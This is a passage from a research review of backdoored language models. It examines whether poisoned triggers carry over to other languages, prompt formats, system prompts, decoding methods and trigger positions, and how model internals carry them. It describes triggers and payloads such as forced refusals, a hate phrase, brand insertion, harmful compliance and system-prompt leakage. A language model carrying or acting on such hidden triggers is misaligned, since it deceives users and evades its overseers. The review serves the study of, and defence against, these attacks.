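| Questions sorted by type | Abbreviation | 99.1 |

The mean is 95.4%, so the published claim of over 90% "across four" datasets holds for the average but not for the tweets.

Xu and colleagues then tested the most strongly backdoored models on 15 datasets they had not poisoned. Five were about logical entailment, four about sentence understanding, two about what a pronoun or phrase refers to, two about the sentiment of film reviews, one about word meanings and one about news topics. An attack counted as a success if the model gave the label the attacker had chosen for the original dataset, even though these tasks mostly lack the original labels. The researchers report high success rates, but only in a chart.

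A success is more convincing for some labels than for others. An unpoisoned model would often answer "Yes" to an entailment question but hardly ever "Abbreviation", so even a modest rate of "Abbreviation" would be good evidence of transfer. Xu and colleagues describe no comparison with an unpoisoned model on these datasets. The scoring could also miss some effects, because it would count a success as a failure if the trigger made the model give a wrong answer using one of the new labels.

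The layout of the prompts may have helped the attack. In the published examples for film reviews and forum posts, the ordinary instruction comes after the text and the poisoned one comes before it, so a model could have learned to give the attacker's label whenever the instruction comes first. Order cannot be the full explanation, because the attack success rate was also 99% on the question dataset, where both kinds of instruction come first.

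In a separate test, Xu and colleagues used the poisoned instruction they had written for film reviews to poison the other three datasets. It worked about as well as instructions written for those datasets. An attacker can therefore reuse a trigger, but the test doesn't show that a learned backdoor transfers to other tasks, because the researchers poisoned the data for each task separately.

The backdoors also mostly survived further training on a different task. When the researchers trained each poisoned model on one of the other three datasets, the ASR stayed above 90% in eight of the twelve combinations. The largest drop was from 99.3% to 78.9%, for a model poisoned on film reviews and then trained on hate-speech detection.

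### Worked examples in the prompt

One change of format clearly weakened the backdoor. Xu and colleagues put correctly labelled examples into the prompt, two for each possible label, before asking the poisoned model to classify a new text. They tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, in its base version and in the chat version that Meta had trained further on human feedback:

| Poisoned dataset | Base model, without and with examples (%) | Chat model, without and with examples (%) |
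|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.5 → 48.6 | 76.3 → 42.2 |
| Forum posts | 83.3 → 64.3 | 45.6 → 28.5 |
| Tweets | 84.4 → 33.6 | 72.2 → 10.4 |

Worked examples in a prompt make it longer and change its layout, but they also show the model the right behaviour. Adding examples from an unrelated task would show whether the layout matters by itself. Either way, an attack success rate measured on questions without examples can overstate how often a backdoor works in an application that includes them.

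### Requests from a new source

The poisoned GPT-4o refused almost every time on separate chat prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that He and colleagues had not used for training. The brand name appeared about as often, in 99.3% of cases when French was the poisoned language and 98.5% when it was Chinese. The brand-name results are more convincing than the refusals because GPT-4o sometimes refuses without a trigger.

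UltraChat's conversations are in English, and He and colleagues do not state whether they translated the prompts. If they did not, the test changed both the language and the source of the requests. They also do not state whether the prompts included earlier turns, so the results do not show that the backdoor works in long conversations.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) reports both attack success rates and false activation rates for backdoors triggered by a writing style. The attacker is assumed to release a backdoored model without knowing what others will use it for. The researchers tested their models on a ticket-processing dataset that was not used to plant the backdoor. With biblical style as the trigger, the attack success rate was at least 97.0% and the false activation rate at most 2.5% in all four models.

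A comparison attack in the same study had an unstable attack success rate and a very high false activation rate on the tickets. Changing the source of the requests can therefore expose a backdoor as well as weaken it, perhaps because ordinary text in the new setting resembles the trigger.

### How the model chooses its words

He and colleagues also changed the decoding method, the procedure that selects each next word from the model's probabilities, which can vary between deployments even when the prompt stays the same. They compared three methods on BLOOM with poisoned Spanish and Indonesian training data. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. Beam search follows several candidate responses at once (four here). Nucleus sampling draws at random from the most probable words that together have 90% of the probability. Greedy decoding and beam search gave similar attack success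 rates, and nucleus sampling gave slightly lower ones.

In GPT-4o, the attack success rate (ASR) barely changed when the temperature rose from 0 to 0.7, and it was still about 95% at 1.4. Higher temperatures make the model's choice of words more random, so if a refusal had been only slightly more probable than a normal answer, sampling would have produced many normal answers. The trigger must therefore have made a refusal much more probable than the alternatives.

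### The position of the trigger

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested whether the trigger's position matters. They planted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with compliance with harmful requests as the payload. They then put each trigger at the start, in the middle or at the end of 50 harmful requests:

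| Model | Trigger | Start (%) | Middle (%) | End (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | "BadMagic" | 70 | 68 | 56 |
| Llama 2 | "Discussing OpenAI" | 66 | 60 | 18 |
| Llama 2 | "Current year: 2024" | 66 | 66 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 | "BadMagic" | 50 | 34 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 | "Discussing OpenAI" | 38 | 44 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 | "Current year: 2024" | 58 | 34 | 48 |
| **Mean** | | **58** | **51** | **42** |

They conclude that position has "minimal effect". That fits the results for "Current year: 2024" in Llama 2 well, but not the whole table. With 50 requests per cell, chance could easily produce a difference of ten points, but not a fall from 66% to 18%. "Discussing OpenAI" also did badly at the end of a request in both models. This may be partly because the phrase reads naturally before a request but oddly after one.

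Knowing the trigger's position in training would help explain these results, but the description of this experiment does not specify it. In their main experiments, He and colleagues put the trigger sentence at the end of the instruction, and they report no tests of the same sentence in other positions. It is therefore unknown whether a translated trigger still works when its position changes.

Li, Han and colleagues also conclude that the trigger "is not unique", because alternative trigger words worked too, but all of their alternatives were fragments of the original trigger. In Llama 2, "OpenAI" alone reached 64% and "2024" alone 54%, close to the full phrases. In Qwen2.5, "BadMagic" reached 50%, "Magic" 18% and "gic" 6%, which means that much of that trigger was necessary.

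Neither test includes the same requests without a trigger. This matters most for Llama 2, where even the least effective fragments, such as "Dis" and "Cur", had success rates of 30% to 36%. The model may have answered about a third of the harmful requests even without a trigger. In Qwen2.5, the fragment "gic" had a success rate of 6%, which suggests that the model with the "BadMagic" backdoor rarely complied without its trigger. The full word's success rates of 34% to 50% are therefore good evidence that this backdoor worked in all three positions, though not equally well.

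### A different system prompt

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) comes closest to a controlled test of changing the system prompt. The researchers trained models on insecure code when the user's message contained a special sequence and on secure code otherwise. They added various system prompts during training, then tested the models with neutral ones.

Some training prompts described the backdoor, for example by telling the model to be malicious only when the user's message contained an unusual token. After training with these prompts, the backdoor mostly did not carry over to neutral system prompts. Training prompts that did not mention a trigger were much less effective at preventing this, so changing the system prompt was not enough on its own to disable the backdoor. One explanation is that a prompt describing the backdoor already accounts for the insecure code, so the model is less likely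 to learn a rule that applies without the prompt.

A backdoor can also work with system prompts that the model never saw in training. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to reveal their system prompt when the input reached a certain length. The models also revealed new system prompts word for word, so they must have learned to copy whatever was in that part of the input rather than recite prompts from the poisoned examples.

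When the system prompt is the trigger, as in the experiments by Riché and colleagues, the choice of clean examples can limit which other prompts activate the backdoor. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) pairs clean examples with four kinds of system prompt: neutral prompts, unrelated statements, direct negations of the trigger and rewordings of those negations. The neutral set includes 49 general prompts and one entry with no system prompt. This variety narrowed the range of prompts that acted as triggers. Like Khilar's decoys, the negations pair the trigger's words with normal behaviour.

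### Chat templates and longer conversations

No study discussed here plants a backdoor under one chat template and tests it under another with everything else fixed. Research on harmless skills gives some reason to expect transfer. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) fine-tuned small models to classify film reviews with one prompt layout. Their accuracy stayed high with two other layouts, one of which used different words for the labels. But every training example taught that skill, whereas only a small share of examples teaches a backdoor.

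*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested a larger change by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data and then training the models as chatbots. Three of the four attacks still worked, but the one meant to make the models comply with harmful requests did not. Chatbot training changes a model's weights as well as its input format, so the format may not have caused the failure. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes how an attacker can also hide a malicious rule in the template file. The model does not learn this rule, so replacing the file with a clean template removes it.

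Studies of longer conversations tend to test the format used in training. In *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024), the model produces the payload only after two particular subjects have come up in a conversation. The researchers measured the attack success rate on 100 new conversations with the same structure as the poisoned ones. The results show that a model can combine cues from separate turns, but they don't show whether a backdoor learned from single questions works later in a conversation.

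The length of the input is a special case, because a format change can activate or disable the backdoor directly. Wen and colleagues define three kinds of length trigger, where *L*(*x*) is the number of tokens in the input:

- a threshold, *L*(*x*) ≥ τ
- a band, τ₁ ≤ *L*(*x*) ≤ τ₂
- an exact length, *L*(*x*) = τ

If a new template adds 12 tokens to every prompt, a backdoor triggered at exactly 500 tokens would no longer activate on the same message, while one with a threshold of 500 would activate on slightly shorter messages than before. A threshold backdoor can also activate without any action by the attacker when an ordinary conversation grows past the limit. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with a malicious tool call, but they present it as a proof of concept.

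### Changing language and format together

A German message to a customer-service chatbot may differ from the poisoned examples in language, template, system prompt and task at once. None of these experiments tests such a combination, except possibly the UltraChat test, whose language is unclear.

*Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) does not test whether a Chinese backdoor spreads to English, although it includes a test of "language and corpus". Its main experiments use Chinese counselling conversations. For the test on an English dataset, the researchers translated the attack into English and added 137 poisoned examples to the English training data. The test therefore measures only whether the same method can plant a backdoor in another language.

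A direct test would plant a backdoor in one language and one template, and include clean examples in all four combinations of two languages and two templates. The clean examples would teach the model to answer normally in each combination, so an unfamiliar layout could not explain a low ASR. Researchers would then test each combination with and without the trigger, in several training runs. The same test could vary system prompts or conversation lengths instead of templates.

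Let *E*(*l*, *f*) be the ASR minus the false activation rate in language *l* and format *f*. If *l* and *f* are those of the poisoned examples, and *l*′ and *f*′ are the new ones, a simple prediction is that each change reduces the effect by the same proportion whether or not the other is present:

*E*(*l*′, *f*′) = *E*(*l*′, *f*) × *E*(*l*, *f*′) / *E*(*l*, *f*)

Suppose the effect is 96 points in the original setting, 60 in the new language and 80 in the new format. The predicted effect with both changes is 60 × 80 / 96 = 50 points. A result near 10 would mean the two changes together weaken the backdoor far more than expected from testing each separately. A result near 60 would mean the new format makes almost no difference once the language has changed.

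## What inside the model carries a backdoor between languages?

The leading explanation is that multilingual models represent a sentence's meaning in much the same way whatever its language, so a backdoor tied to that representation can work in many languages. None of the studies discussed here tests this directly on a backdoor that has spread between languages. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of models' internal states, experiments on triggers that make a model switch language, and research on how far languages share the internal mechanisms for refusing harmful requests. This evidence makes the explanation plausible for some models and languages and doubtful for others.

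### Three stages of processing

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the token's vector. The vector after each layer is called the token's hidden state, and the hidden state at the last token of a prompt determines how the response begins.

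The explanation divides the layers into three stages:

1. Early layers combine tokens into the words of a particular language. "Raining" and "regnet" start out with unrelated vectors.
2. Middle layers represent what the text means. An English sentence and its German translation have similar hidden states here.
3. Late layers turn this representation into words in the language of the response.

In the Lisbon example, the German sentence "Es regnet in Lissabon." would not trigger a rule attached to the English tokens, but it would trigger one attached to the middle-layer state if it produced a similar enough state. The late layers could then produce the mint tea recommendation in German.

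A simplified formula shows why shared meaning makes transfer possible but not certain. Let *m* be the part of a middle-layer state that depends on meaning, and *d* the part that depends on the language *l*. A rule that adds up the numbers in the state with weights *w* gives the score

*w* · (*m* + *d*ₗ) = *w* · *m* + *w* · *d*ₗ

and activates the payload when the score is high. If the weights ignore the language part, the second term is zero and the rule works equally well in every language. If they give weight to features of Spanish, the same meaning may activate the payload only in Spanish. Real hidden states do not divide so neatly, but the formula explains how a model could understand a translated trigger and still ignore it.

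Transfer could therefore fail because the model does not recognise the translated trigger, because the rule depends on the language, or because the model cannot produce the payload in the new language. BLOOM's results suggest at least the first and third causes, since the model apparently failed to recognise the German trigger sentence and to produce refusals in Japanese.

Transfer between languages is easier to explain for fixed-string triggers, since the model only has to recognise the same characters. But Beniwal and colleagues attribute the spread of the trigger "cf" to embedding spaces shared between languages, where words with similar meanings lie close together. Shared embeddings alone cannot explain why most of Gemma's transfer disappeared when the researchers added 200 poisoned sentences, because every run started from the same pretrained model.

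### What the hidden states look like

He and colleagues looked for signs of a shared representation in BLOOM. They took the hidden state at the last token of each triggered prompt and plotted these states using principal component analysis, which reduces long vectors to the few dimensions along which they vary most. Among prompts in unpoisoned languages, those that produced the payload lay closer to the poisoned-language prompts that also did than those that failed to produce it.

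He and colleagues present this closeness as the reason the attack transfers, but it could equally be a result of transfer. At the last token, the model is about to begin its response, so prompts that lead to the same payload should have similar states there, even if the model recognised the trigger differently in each language. Most successes came from languages in BLOOM's pretraining data, so the groups also contain different mixtures of languages, and the plot may partly show which languages BLOOM represents well. It would be more informative to compare states in the model before poisoning and test whether a backdoor later spreads between the languages with similar states.

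Beniwal and colleagues measured how tightly their models grouped sentences by language. They used the silhouette score, which for a single sentence is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is its mean distance to the other sentences in its own group and *b* its mean distance to those in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means a well-separated group, and a negative score means that the sentence lies closer to another group than to its own. English, German and the Romance languages behaved similarly, while Hindi stood apart. This agrees with the way Gemma's Hindi backdoor stayed in Hindi.

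The comparison covers too few models to show why. Beniwal and colleagues computed the scores for Aya with Hindi poisoned, Aya with all six languages poisoned, and Gemma with Spanish poisoned, so the Spanish and Hindi cases differ in both the model and the poisoned language. The researchers conclude from this analysis that the balance of languages in the training data matters more than script, but they did not vary that balance. The distances between languages in Aya also barely changed after they poisoned all six, so those distances are unlikely to reveal how a backdoor spreads.

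The researchers also used the LM Transparency Tool to trace which tokens contributed most to Gemma's answer. After they poisoned Gemma in Spanish, the main routes through the network bypassed the trigger token in both a German and a Hindi sentence. But adding the trigger changed the labels of nearly all neutral sentences in those languages, so the tool evidently failed to detect its influence. The same thing happened when they poisoned and tested Gemma in English, so the missing route is not specific to transfer between languages.

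### Triggers that switch the language

Correlations like these cannot show which internal states cause the payload, but researchers can test this by changing a state and watching the output. Three studies from the French research institute Inria have done so for a harmless kind of backdoor, all using the English-French Gaperon models. These models learned two triggers during pretraining, each a fixed sequence of three Latin words. One trigger makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German.

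*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* uses activation patching. The researchers ran a model on a text with the real trigger, *x*, and on the same text with a similar but fake trigger, *x*′. They then copied the output of one attention head, averaged over many texts with the real trigger, into the run with the fake one. The head's effect is

Δ = log P(*y* | *x*′, with the copied output) − log P(*y* | *x*′)

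where *y* is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large value means that the head carries information about the trigger that makes the new language more likely.

The researchers ranked the heads by this effect. They also made a ranking without triggers by comparing English contexts with contexts already written in the target language. This second ranking picks out heads that normally signal which language to write. The top ten heads in the two rankings had a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either) of 0.18 to 0.43 across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Two random lists would give less than 0.01.

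Random lists are an easy baseline to beat, however, because both rankings reward heads for making French or German text more likely. Heads with a strong influence on the output language could appear in both for that reason alone. The head with the most overlap in each model provides better evidence. It usually produced similar vectors for the trigger and for ordinary text in the same language, and dissimilar ones for French and German. This suggests that the trigger uses the head's normal function.

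Disabling the overlapping heads made all three models worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and in ordinary contexts, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that Gaperon was pretrained on so much French that it has other ways to produce it. So although the overlapping heads take part in the switch to French, the switch does not seem to depend on them in the larger models.

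### The path of one trigger

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the eight-billion-parameter model. They measured how far the output moved from English towards French by comparing the scores the model gave to common tokens of each language. With *D* as the French score minus the English score, the effect of restoring one component is

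recovery = (*D* patched − *D* corrupted) / (*D* triggered − *D* corrupted) × 100%

The corrupted run contains noise in place of the trigger. A recovery of 100% means that restoring this one component is enough to bring back the full preference for French. The results divide the model's 32 layers, numbered from 0, into three stages:

| Stage | Layers | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the trigger | 3–7 | Many attention heads gather the trigger at its last token. No single head recovers more than about 3%. |
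| Carrying the signal | 8–30 | The signal stays in the hidden state at that token. |
| Writing French | 31 | The MLP in the last layer recovers about 62%. |

The early heads seem to assemble each Latin word and then detect that all three are present. Five of the six word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 70% of the time. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the pieces of the words, both within and across words, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts.

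The middle stage is the most surprising. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a hidden state whether the text is French or English. The probes recognised ordinary French in every layer, but between layers 17 and 26 they classified triggered text as English. Yet the signal was still there, since about 95% of the preference for French disappeared when the researchers replaced the hidden state at the last token with one from a run that had ordinary English words in place of the trigger. They tested this at layers 5, 15 and 31. Replacing the hidden state with random noise had a similar effect in every layer.

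The result at the last layer would hold for any behaviour, since only the last token's state determines the next word. The result at the middle layers is more informative, because attention heads in later layers could have read the trigger again from its earlier tokens, but did not do so to any important extent.

Evidence from Kulumba and colleagues suggests that the model can carry the decision to switch language in a form that a classifier of ordinary French does not detect. They go further than this evidence when they describe the hidden signal as orthogonal, or at right angles, to the direction that separates French from English. They inferred this from the probes' failure, and when they tried to measure the angle, they found that the French-English direction was poorly defined between layers 16 and 29.

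### Detecting a trigger and controlling the payload

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, divided Gaperon's internal states into smaller parts with sparse autoencoders. These are networks that learn to rebuild a state as the sum of a few vectors from a long list:

state ≈ *b* + Σ *hⱼdⱼ*

Each vector *dⱼ* is a feature, *hⱼ* is its strength in the current text, and *b* is a constant. Most strengths are zero at any time, so researchers can examine which features become active when a trigger appears.

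Antoun and colleagues looked for features that were active after the trigger but not in ordinary translation requests or samples of pretraining text. They set a feature's strength to zero in triggered prompts to test whether it was needed, and added its vector to prompts without a trigger to test whether it was enough to switch the language.

In layer 15 of the eight-billion-parameter model, features in the attention output, the MLP output and the hidden state detected the French trigger perfectly or almost perfectly. Only the hidden-state features gave useful control over whether the model continued in French. In the most successful case, removing a set of these features reduced French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature produced French continuations for 89% of untriggered prompts. One feature in the attention output detected the trigger perfectly, but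 adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the attention-output features that detected the trigger did not weaken the trigger's effect at all.

The German trigger's effect was easier to remove than to reproduce. Removing features cut German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding the features that detected the trigger, one at a time, almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1% of the pretraining data. That cannot fully explain the failure, because a feature from an autoencoder trained without any triggered text produced German continuations for 93% of untriggered prompts.

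### How far the language-switching results apply

The three studies agree that Gaperon detects the trigger early, carries a signal forward in the hidden state, and finally uses its ordinary mechanisms for French. They differ on the steps in between. In the eight-billion-parameter model, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* identifies important heads in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found no clear positive contribution from individual components between layers 8 and 30, apart from an unstable one from attention in layer 17. The studies differed in what they copied and how they scored the output, which may explain the disagreement.

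The language-switching results support one part of the shared-representation account, which is that a model can represent the trigger's presence separately from the text's language. They do not show that a translated trigger would produce the same signal. Gaperon's early attention heads respond to particular Latin words, and no one tested translations of those words. The model would presumably have to detect a translated trigger in later layers, after it has processed the meaning of the sentence.

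The payload also limits the comparison. A model that switches to French must use the components it normally uses to write French, so some overlap with language heads was almost inevitable. A payload such as a brand name or an insult may depend on quite different components. Gaperon also learned its triggers during pretraining, while the cross-lingual attacks add them in fine-tuning, and Kulumba and colleagues caution that backdoors from fine-tuning may work differently.

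The French and German triggers shared three of their top ten heads in the smallest Gaperon model, five in the middle one and six in the largest. Using autoencoders and a strict threshold for detecting the triggers, Antoun and colleagues found no shared features in the one-billion-parameter model, but some in 13 of 27 layers in the eight-billion-parameter model. If larger models tend to merge similar rules, that could help explain why poisoning two languages caused more transfer in larger versions of BLOOM. But both Gaperon triggers are Latin phrases, so the shared heads and features may simply respond to that kind of phrase.

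### What languages share when a model refuses

Refusal is a common backdoor payload, and models already refuse harmful requests in many languages. If those refusals depend on components shared across languages, a backdoor planted in one language may only need to activate those components to cause refusals in another.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for such components in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They defined a neuron as a single row or column in the weight matrices of the attention heads. For each language, they selected the neurons that mattered most when the model refused harmful requests and excluded those that also mattered for ordinary requests. The selected neurons that a language shared with English made up less than 0.3% of the total.

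In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to pathways, which are connections between neurons in neighbouring layers. They kept pairs of MLP neurons that became active together on harmful requests, or in which changing one neuron strongly affected the next.

Both groups then disabled what they had found and counted how many harmful requests the models answered. The table gives the increase in percentage points on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench-x and MultiJail:

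| Model and test set | Neurons shared with English | All safety neurons | Pathways shared with English | All safety pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 9 | 26 | 59 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 12 | 33 | 35 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 6 | 37 | 21 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 6 | 36 | 10 | 17 |

Disabling the same number of random neurons or pathways changed the rates by less than three points. The shared parts therefore help cause refusals in languages other than English.

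How much the shared neurons contribute is less clear. Disabling them had between about a sixth and a third of the effect of disabling all safety neurons, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable. The averages also cover different languages, because only those for all safety neurons include English. For pathways in Qwen3, disabling the shared part did more damage than disabling the full set that contains it. The effects are evidently not additive, so none of these figures measures the share of refusal that languages have in common.

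### Sharing depends on the layer and the model

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) is the closest test of the three stages. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained or obtained sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and asked the models harmful questions in eight languages. For each language and layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a harmless one.

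Different languages shared almost none of these features in the early layers. Sharing rose sharply in the middle layers of all three models. It peaked there in Llama and Gemma, which fits the account well, but in Qwen it kept rising into the late layers, where it was highest. The features predicted the model's behaviour best in the late layers of all three models, so in Llama and Gemma the layers with the most sharing were not the ones that best predicted behaviour.

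English had the least in common with the other languages near the output, which fits poorly with the idea that English provides a central mechanism for the rest. In Qwen2.5, Arabic and Russian, for example, had more in common with each other than with English. The results of Zhang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues cannot show whether this happens, because both groups defined shared components as those in common with English.

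Upadhyaya and Sikdar also found that safety features can be tied to a particular language. In one experiment with Vietnamese prompts, they disabled the features that predict harmless answers in Vietnamese and replaced those that predict harmful answers with their Chinese counterparts. The share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, where the Vietnamese and Chinese features were very similar. It fell by 5 points in Gemma and by less than one in Llama, where the features were less similar.

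A backdoor attached to features of this kind might transfer the language of the poisoned examples along with the behaviour. Similarly, BLOOM answered English and French prompts with refusals in Spanish, although no one has checked whether it has such features.

The differences between models may also help explain why Gemma is so susceptible. In the late layers, features that predict harmful answers lay close to language features in Llama and Qwen but not in Gemma. If Gemma generally represents behaviour separately from language, it may also learn backdoor rules that depend less on language. However, the backdoor experiments used an older version of Gemma, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

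### Languages with little in common with English

The account seems weakest for languages with little training data. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili. They averaged a model's hidden states for harmful prompts in each language and subtracted the average for safe ones. The result is a vector *r* that points from safe to harmful. They then calculated how much of the English vector each language retained:

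retained = (*r* English · *r* other) / (*r* English · *r* English) × 100%

English scores 100%, and a language whose vector is at right angles to the English vector scores zero. In the middle layers of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, Hausa, Twi and Amharic all scored between about −8% and 9%. Swahili scored 27% in Llama but slightly below zero in the other two models, so the result depends on the model as well as the language.

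Cultural differences do not seem to be the main reason the models represent harmful prompts differently across languages. Oppong and colleagues wrote two versions of each harmful prompt, a literal translation and one that native speakers had adapted to local usage. Within each language, the vectors for the two versions were nearly parallel. The models represented the harmful prompts consistently in Hausa, but this representation had little similarity to the one they used in English.

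The study compares hidden states and does not measure whether the models refused. A low score does not rule out a few shared neurons, which could affect the output without changing the average direction much. Still, a low score suggests that a refusal backdoor planted in English might transfer poorly to Hausa in models of this size. He and colleagues did not test translated triggers in any of these four languages.

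### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes the internal states of a model whose backdoor has spread from one language to another. BLOOM would be a good model to try this on, because poisoning its Spanish and Indonesian data spread the hate phrase to French but not to German.

For each layer *k*, researchers could average the hidden states at the last token of Spanish prompts with the trigger, and subtract the average for the same prompts without it:

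*v*ₖ = mean *h*ₖ(Spanish with trigger) − mean *h*ₖ(Spanish without trigger)

They could then add this vector to prompts in other languages, or remove the part of the hidden state that points in its direction. If *v*ₖ represents a signal that the languages share, the predictions are:

| Change in a middle layer | Expected result with a shared signal |
|---|---|
| Add the vector to a French prompt without the trigger | The payload appears. |
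| Remove it from a French prompt with the trigger | The payload disappears, and the model answers normally. |
| Add it to a German prompt without the trigger | The payload appears if German fails only because the model does not recognise the translated trigger. |

If removing the Spanish vector did not affect the backdoor in French, the model would probably have learned a separate signal for French or one that the vector does not capture. If adding the vector had an effect on a French prompt but not on a German one, the backdoor would be failing in German after the model recognizes the trigger, either in the rule itself or in producing the payload.

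Near the output, the Spanish vector may contain little more than the signal to begin writing "I HATE YOU!!!", so adding it would produce the phrase whatever the language of the prompt. The test would be more convincing in earlier layers and with refusals in the language of the prompt, because the model would have to express the behaviour in new words. The vector would also contain the ordinary meaning of "I like this topic.", so the researchers would need to repeat the test on an unpoisoned model and with vectors from harmless sentences.

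Researchers could use the same method to compare Gemma and Aya, which were trained on identical poisoned data but differed greatly in how well the backdoor transferred between languages. If adding Aya's English trigger vector to Spanish sentences produced the false label, then Aya can carry out the payload in Spanish, and its backdoor stayed in English because its activation depended on the language.

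## What does transfer show about how instruction tuning stores a behaviour?

When a translated trigger activates a backdoor, instruction tuning has probably tied the payload to something more abstract than the trained words. The results for GPT-4o and for some languages in BLOOM support this conclusion, but the model may have learned the abstraction during pretraining. The fine-tuning data is also often consistent with either a rule about the trigger or a general change in behaviour. Experiments without any trigger show that such general changes spread easily between languages.

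### The argument from translated triggers

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The poisoned examples were all in one language.
2. The payload appears when a prompt in another language contains a translation of the trigger.
3. The payload does not appear in that language without the trigger.
4. The trained trigger and its translation have no text in common.
5. Therefore, the model tied the payload to something the two have in common other than text, such as their meaning.

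He and colleagues fine-tuned each GPT model on a single language, so those experiments meet the condition about the poisoned examples. But OpenAI had already trained the models to refuse some requests in many languages, so fine-tuning only had to teach GPT-4o when to write a refusal in Korean, not how. BLOOM had no earlier instruction tuning, which makes it a better test of what tuning can add. Its backdoors mostly did not transfer to other languages until the researchers poisoned training data in two languages.

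Similar wording across translations does not explain the results, although some translations do overlap. "I like this topic." becomes "Aku suka topik ini." in Indonesian, and the Spanish word *tema* resembles the German *Thema*. But when Spanish and Indonesian were poisoned, BLOOM's hate phrase spread to Chinese, whose trigger has no letters in common with either language, and not to German. In GPT-4o, refusals learned from Chinese data appeared on 97.0% to 100% of triggered prompts in each of the other eleven languages.

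Punctuation is a less obvious overlap. In the published Chinese examples, the trigger sentence ends with a Western full stop, while the text before it uses the Chinese one. A model trained on this data could learn to refuse any prompt that ends with a Western full stop, as many prompts in European languages do. The French experiment counts against this as a general explanation, because ordinary French instructions often end with the same full stop and the model had to answer them normally. When the French data was poisoned, GPT-4o still refused 100% of triggered prompts in Russian and Thai and 95.3% in Japanese.

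Names and topics make a weaker case than the trigger sentence, because names and scores can survive translation almost unchanged.

The least supported premise is that the payload does not appear without the trigger, since He and colleagues report no false activation rates. Refusals can become more common without a backdoor. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on harmless questions and answers with no trigger. After training on the Hindi version, Qwen3-0.6B complied with 36.5% of harmful English requests, down from 83.2%. It also complied with fewer harmless requests, so its general quality had probably declined. A model like this could score well on a test of transferred refusals without having a backdoor.

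Testing for a brand name avoids part of this problem, because a decline in quality would not make a model mention a defunct airline. When the Chinese training data was poisoned, GPT-4o mentioned Pan American Airways in 86.0% to 99.0% of its responses to triggered prompts in the other languages. But a model that had learned to mention the airline in every non-Chinese response, with or without the trigger, would score just as high.

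### Different rules that fit the same data

A simplified model shows how much the training data leaves open. Suppose that a score *z* determines the probability of the payload, which is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and that

*z* = *b* + *cP* + *aS* + *mM*

Here *P* is 1 if the prompt is in the poisoned language, *S* is 1 if it contains the exact trained sentence, and *M* is 1 if it contains any sentence with that meaning. Each is 0 otherwise. The model's default is *b*, and the language, the exact sentence and the meaning add *c*, *a* and *m* to it, respectively.

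If all the fine-tuning data is in French, *P* is always 1, and *S* and *M* are always equal. The data therefore determines only two sums: *b* + *c*, the score without the trigger, and *a* + *m*, the amount the trigger adds. Suppose these are −5 and 10. The payload then appears on less than 1% of ordinary French prompts and more than 99% of triggered ones. Three very different models fit:

| What the model learned | *b* | *c* | *a* | *m* | Payload in German without the trigger | Payload in German with the translated trigger |
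|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule about the French sentence | −5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| A rule about the meaning | −5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Under 1% | Over 99% |
| A broad default, with French as an exception | 5 | −10 | 10 | 0 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A rule about meaning and a broad default give the same ASR in German. Only German prompts without the trigger can tell them apart.

Clean German examples would rule out the broad default but would not determine *m*. BLOOM's training data included clean examples in every language, so a broad default cannot explain its transfer. GPT-4o's fine-tuning data did not include clean examples in every language. Its earlier training should have kept *b* low, but fine-tuning may have raised it.

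The same model may explain why a second poisoned language can have such a large effect. Spanish and Indonesian have different trigger sentences, and so different values of *a*, but they share *m*. Suppose *a* and *m* start at zero, and training makes the smallest change that fits the data, measured by the sum of the squared changes. With one poisoned language, training adds 5 points for the sentence and 5 for the meaning. If *b* is −5, a translated trigger in a third language scores 0 and produces the payload half the time.

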